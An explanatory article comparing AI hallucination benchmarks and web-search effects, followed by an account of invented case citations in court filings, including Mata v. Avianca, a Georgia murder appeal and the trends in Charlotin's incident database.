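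Much of the difference comes from how often models decline to answer. AA-Omniscience tells models that declining is better than being wrong, and Haiku often declined. HalluHard asks for a full explanation with references, and a four-paragraph answer contains dozens of specific claims. When Fan and colleagues gave models short factual questions instead, the models declined much more often.

The two rates also divide by different totals. HalluHard divides by all the claims checked, so if 30 of 100 claims fail, the rate is 30%. AA-Omniscience divides only by the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that gets 70 questions right and the other 30 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

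HalluHard also counts some true statements as hallucinations, such as when a model states a fact correctly but cites a paper that does not mention it. The citation misleads readers about the evidence, but the statement is still true, so HalluHard's rates overstate the share of false statements. AA-Omniscience checks only whether the answer is right.

The choice of subject can matter even more. Fan and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-5 family hallucinated at a rate of around 1% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, even without a search engine. But LongFact mostly covers topics with extensive material on the web, while half of HalluHard's research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

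Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models usually declined to answer questions about the invented items and guessed more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's training text contains nothing about an invented title but just enough about an obscure one to make a guess seem worthwhile. Testing a model only with made-up names would therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

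### Invented sources and real sources that don't support the claim

Web search nearly eliminated made-up sources, the most notorious kind of error. The table divides the failures on research questions by whether the cited source was real. The middle column is the total failure rate minus the rate of made-up sources.

| Model | Source missing or wrongly identified | Real source that does not support the claim | Total |
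|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search helped GPT-5.2 almost entirely by improving its references. Nearly half of its claims still cited a real paper that did not support them, about the same share as without search. For Claude Opus 4.5, search both improved the references and halved the share of claims that cited a real but unsupportive paper.

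Fan and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude. The models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, presumably after reading only the title and abstract. Claude cited more encyclopedia articles, which a model can read in full. Claude's lower hallucination rate may therefore reflect easier sources as much as more careful reading, and a specialist might prefer the papers.

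Search did not always reduce hallucinations. In law, Claude's hallucination rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. In programming, GPT-5.2's rate halved to 15.8%, while Claude's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

The errors that remain take longer to find. Anyone can discover that a paper doesn't exist by searching for its title, but someone has to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't contain a claim. Fan and colleagues' students needed about five minutes per claim, and they checked only ten answers. *Axios' AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever (2026)* reports that users easily catch obvious hallucinations but miss plausible citations and confident errors. Hurried raters would probably miss them too.

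### Does search make memory unimportant?

One could object that AA-Omniscience measures a problem users no longer have, because it forbids search, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, which left little room for improvement.

Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for questions that models answered from memory and for others that they answered with a search tool:

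| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models was 46 points from memory and 11 points with search. The two tests used different questions, so the gain for each model is approximate. Claude's low score from memory may also be partly due to the many questions it may have declined to answer.

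Jackson and colleagues give practical reasons for testing models' memory. Searching takes time and money, which a model can save by answering from memory. A model also needs some knowledge to search well, because it has to interpret the context and acronyms in a question. If a user asks about PGGB's latest awards and the model misreads PGGB as an investment fund, it may search for the fund and find nothing about the Production Guild of Great Britain.

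They also argue that a model needs a reliable sense of its own uncertainty to decide when to search. A model that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to look it up, while one that has low confidence in every answer will search unnecessarily. On this view, Claude Haiku 4.5's low hallucination rate is valuable even though its accuracy was only 16%, because a search engine can handle the questions it declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for such models but did not test it.

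The objection is strongest for short questions whose answers appear on an accessible page. If a product always searches before answering them, a model's errors from memory matter much less. The objection is weaker for the long answers in HalluHard, where the models had a search engine and the main failure was incorrect claims about the sources. A better memory might not prevent that failure either, but a model with more knowledge of a field is more likely to detect when a paper's title doesn't match the claim it is cited for.

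### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Benchmarks, by contrast, usually test models through a developer's interface, on questions with settled answers. For the first report on this work, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

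The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and others gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Someone in Scotland could miss out on a benefit by following an accurate description of an English rule.

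Twenty-two questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but repeating them daily can reveal inconsistent answers that a single test would miss. Artificial Analysis asks a model each question once, because the net score hardly changed when it repeated the test ten times on a sample of models. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change, if as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer.

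Full Fact has collected errors that chatbots made about news footage. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. It also said the Metropolitan Police's video of a crowd at a London rally was from a 2020 protest. Questions about images were the weakest area in Google's benchmark, with the three models in the table above scoring between 39% and 46%.

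## Invented citations in court filings

Case law should be one of the easiest subjects to check. Courts publish many of their decisions, most of those have a citation anyone can look up, and many are free online. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep filing documents that cite decisions no court ever made. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such incidents, which held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Looking up the citation before filing would have exposed many of these errors. Others are harder to find because the decision is real but does not support the point it is cited for.

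### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case arose from a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca in New York. The claimant's lawyers asked ChatGPT for precedents because their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal decisions. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing contained invented quotations and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines".

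When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Because the citations and the copies came from the same model, the match between them was no evidence that the cases were real.

In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake.

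### A murder appeal in Georgia

Three years later, the Supreme Court of Georgia had to interrupt a murder appeal to deal with the same problem. FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* reproduces the court's opinion of 5 May 2026. After a trial court sentenced Payne to life in prison plus 13 years, she asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI software to draft the state's briefs opposing that request. She also drafted the order denying it, which the trial court issued in September 2025.

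The order contained nine citations of cases that did not exist or did not support the points they were cited for. After the justices demanded an explanation, the prosecutor identified twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefs. She also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court. She admitted she had not independently verified the AI-generated citations.

Even this court-ordered review was incomplete. The justices found at least one more case that did not support the state's argument. They also noticed that *Bryant v. State*, which the prosecutor had listed as not supporting her point, appeared not to exist.

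The court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and cancelled the trial court's order. It told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had drafted. The justices had not decided Payne's appeal on its merits, because they had spent their time on the citations.

### Does the case exist, and does it support the point?

Two of the Georgia citations show the difference between checking that a case exists and checking that it supports a claim. The prosecutor cited *Bryant v. State* as 268 Ga. App. 362 (2004), which means page 362 of volume 268 of the Georgia Appeals Reports. A program can look up that page and compare the name and year without interpreting any law.

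The lookup works because the index of published decisions is nearly complete. In the detection game that Karbasi and colleagues studied, a statement missing from the stream might be false or might not have appeared yet. But if a case is missing from a complete set of law reports, it is not a published case. Unpublished decisions are an exception. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Shay Elbaum's proposal to require filers to attach copies of any unpublished decisions they cite. After *Mata*, a court would also need to know where the copies came from.

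The other citation, *Hamm v. State*, is a real decision from 2014, but it does not support the state's argument. To find that out, someone has to read the decision and compare it with the brief. Searching for matching words is not enough, because a judgment may describe an argument in order to reject it, and a later court may have overruled the decision.

Two justices in *Payne* thought the court should not have admonished the district attorney, and the published opinion includes their reasons. A brief could quote those reasons word for word and cite *Payne* as support for the view the court rejected. A program that checked only whether the case exists and the quotation is accurate would not catch the error.

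Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. If each lookup takes 20 seconds, a person needs ten minutes to confirm that all the cases exist. If reading the relevant pages takes ten minutes per case, checking that they support the brief takes five hours. Software shortens both jobs but is less reliable at checking support. A program as accurate as HalluHard's checker would be wrong about whether the case exists for about one of the 30 citations, and about whether it supports the brief for nearly four. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, PelAIkan, from his work on the database.

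People who correct a filing sometimes fix only what is easy to detect. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing attributed invented quotations to real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

Some inventions concern the evidence in a case rather than case law. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that a defence lawyer in a New Mexico murder appeal filed a brief containing witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to find the error, because no database of judgments would reveal it.

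### Why cheap checks go undone

The Georgia citations got past the prosecutor, her office and the trial court before the justices questioned them. Each reader may have assumed that another had checked them, and a correctly formatted citation raises little suspicion. People also tend to over-rely on an AI system's assessments, as DeepMind's raters did.

Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to find mistakes, but they sometimes miss them or do not report them. Currier quotes a June 2026 *ABA Journal* article reporting that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to identify fake citations in their opponents' filings. In at least two cases, judges refused legal fees or relief to lawyers who had not pointed out such errors.

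Many filers have no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of Charlotin's database from October 2026. Of its 1,492 American entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of his 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. Neither collection shows that unrepresented people make more errors per filing, as Lee points out for his own. But many of them have never learned to read a judgment, so even a free copy of the decision may not help them tell whether it supports their case.

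### What the count can show

Charlotin's total has grown quickly. His page cites a French news article from July 2025 with a count of 160 cases. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 six months later. New cases per quarter nevertheless fell over the first three quarters of 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. The fourth quarter had 117 when Robert's article appeared on 23 November.

Neither trend measures how often models make mistakes. The count depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those contain a false citation, and how often a court notices and writes about it. These imaginary figures show how the total can rise while accuracy improves:

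| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with a false citation | 2% | 1% |
| Share of those that a court writes about | 5% | 10% |
| Cases in the database | 100 | 400 |

The number of cases quadruples even though the error rate halves. Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so nobody can calculate a rate from the real count. Charlotin also covers the United States better than other countries because US court records are easier to obtain.

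He counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out mere allegations and does not track every fake citation. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

The quarterly decline is probably real but smaller than it looks. Between 10 October and 23 November, the database grew by 150 cases, from 2,184 to 2,334, but only 117 of the cases in it by then were decided in the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the additions were therefore older decisions, and the figures for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more. Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. The *Payne* opinion came nearly eight months after the faulty order, so this autumn's cases partly reflect older models.

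Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which fits the fall in invented references on HalluHard once models could search the web. But a shift from invented cases to misdescribed ones would also lower the count, since courts are less likely to notice those. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents*, from Social Science Space (2026), found that fabricated citations were the most common type in the database up to December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

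Charlotin and Lee disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. Lee had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but writes that he was proved wrong. The 2,334 cases are few compared with the number of documents that courts receive, but they include only the errors that someone caught.

Research on scientific papers shows how invented citations could be measured better. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication had caught only a fraction. The audit could find errors that no editor had noticed because it started from the papers, not from complaints about them.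 A similar audit of a random sample of court filings would give an error rate. Oliver Roberts, also in Lawyer Ex Machina, proposes requiring courts to report AI-related sanctions centrally, which would improve the count of known cases but still miss the unnoticed ones.

### Research tools that search case law

Lawyers can use research products that retrieve decisions from a legal database before a language model writes the answer. In principle, this prevents most invented cases because the model works from real ones. The product can still retrieve an irrelevant decision, or the model can misread a relevant one.

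A 2025 Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Vendors have had time to improve these tools since then, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. General models with web search failed on about a third of the claims in HalluHard's legal questions, but the two studies used different questions and definitions, so legal databases may still help despite the similar numbers.

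Lawyers who use specialist AI tools still need to check the output. In *Farris*, decided by a federal appeals court in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

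The database can't show whether these products are safer than ordinary chatbots. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that filers of hallucinated material most often used chatbots. But Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear more often simply because more people use it.

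### The duty to verify

Courts have mostly made the person who files a document responsible for checking it, whatever software produced it. Georgia's Supreme Court has no rule against responsible use of AI, but its Rule 7 requires lawyers to check carefully that their filings are truthful and accurate. The UNC Law Library reports that another state changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

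Some judges also require filers to disclose their use of AI. The superior court in Cherokee County, Georgia, began doing so after the *Payne* case, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court filings* (2026). Disclosure may help a judge decide which documents to examine, but it does not show that the citations are right. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it.

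Penalties vary widely. In cases involving American lawyers where a sum was recorded, Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, though some of these sums include the other side's legal fees. Courts tend to punish dishonesty more severely than the original mistake. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports.

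The main advantage of this approach is that it leaves little doubt about who must check the citations. A lawyer can't blame the software, and the person who signs a brief usually knows what each citation is meant to prove. Courts agree less about whether to hold supervisors responsible. Georgia's justices admonished the district attorney's office as well as the prosecutor, over the objection of two colleagues. In the case Brinsa describes, the court ordered the lawyer, not his firm, to pay $2,500.

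The duty is also an inefficient way to correct a model. If a chatbot misdescribes the same decision to a thousand lawyers, each of them has to discover the error separately. A developer could instead build the existence check into the product and run it on every citation the product generates. When checks fail, much of the harm falls on other people, such as Payne, whose appeal was delayed.

A lawyer's correction also may not reach the company that trained the model. The lawyer deletes the false citation and the judge writes an order, but the model can still produce the same citation for the next user. Developers could collect these rulings as training data, since Charlotin publishes his database for free reuse and courts have already examined most of the errors in it. That would give them a few thousand expert labels, mostly for mistakes conspicuous enough for a court to catch.
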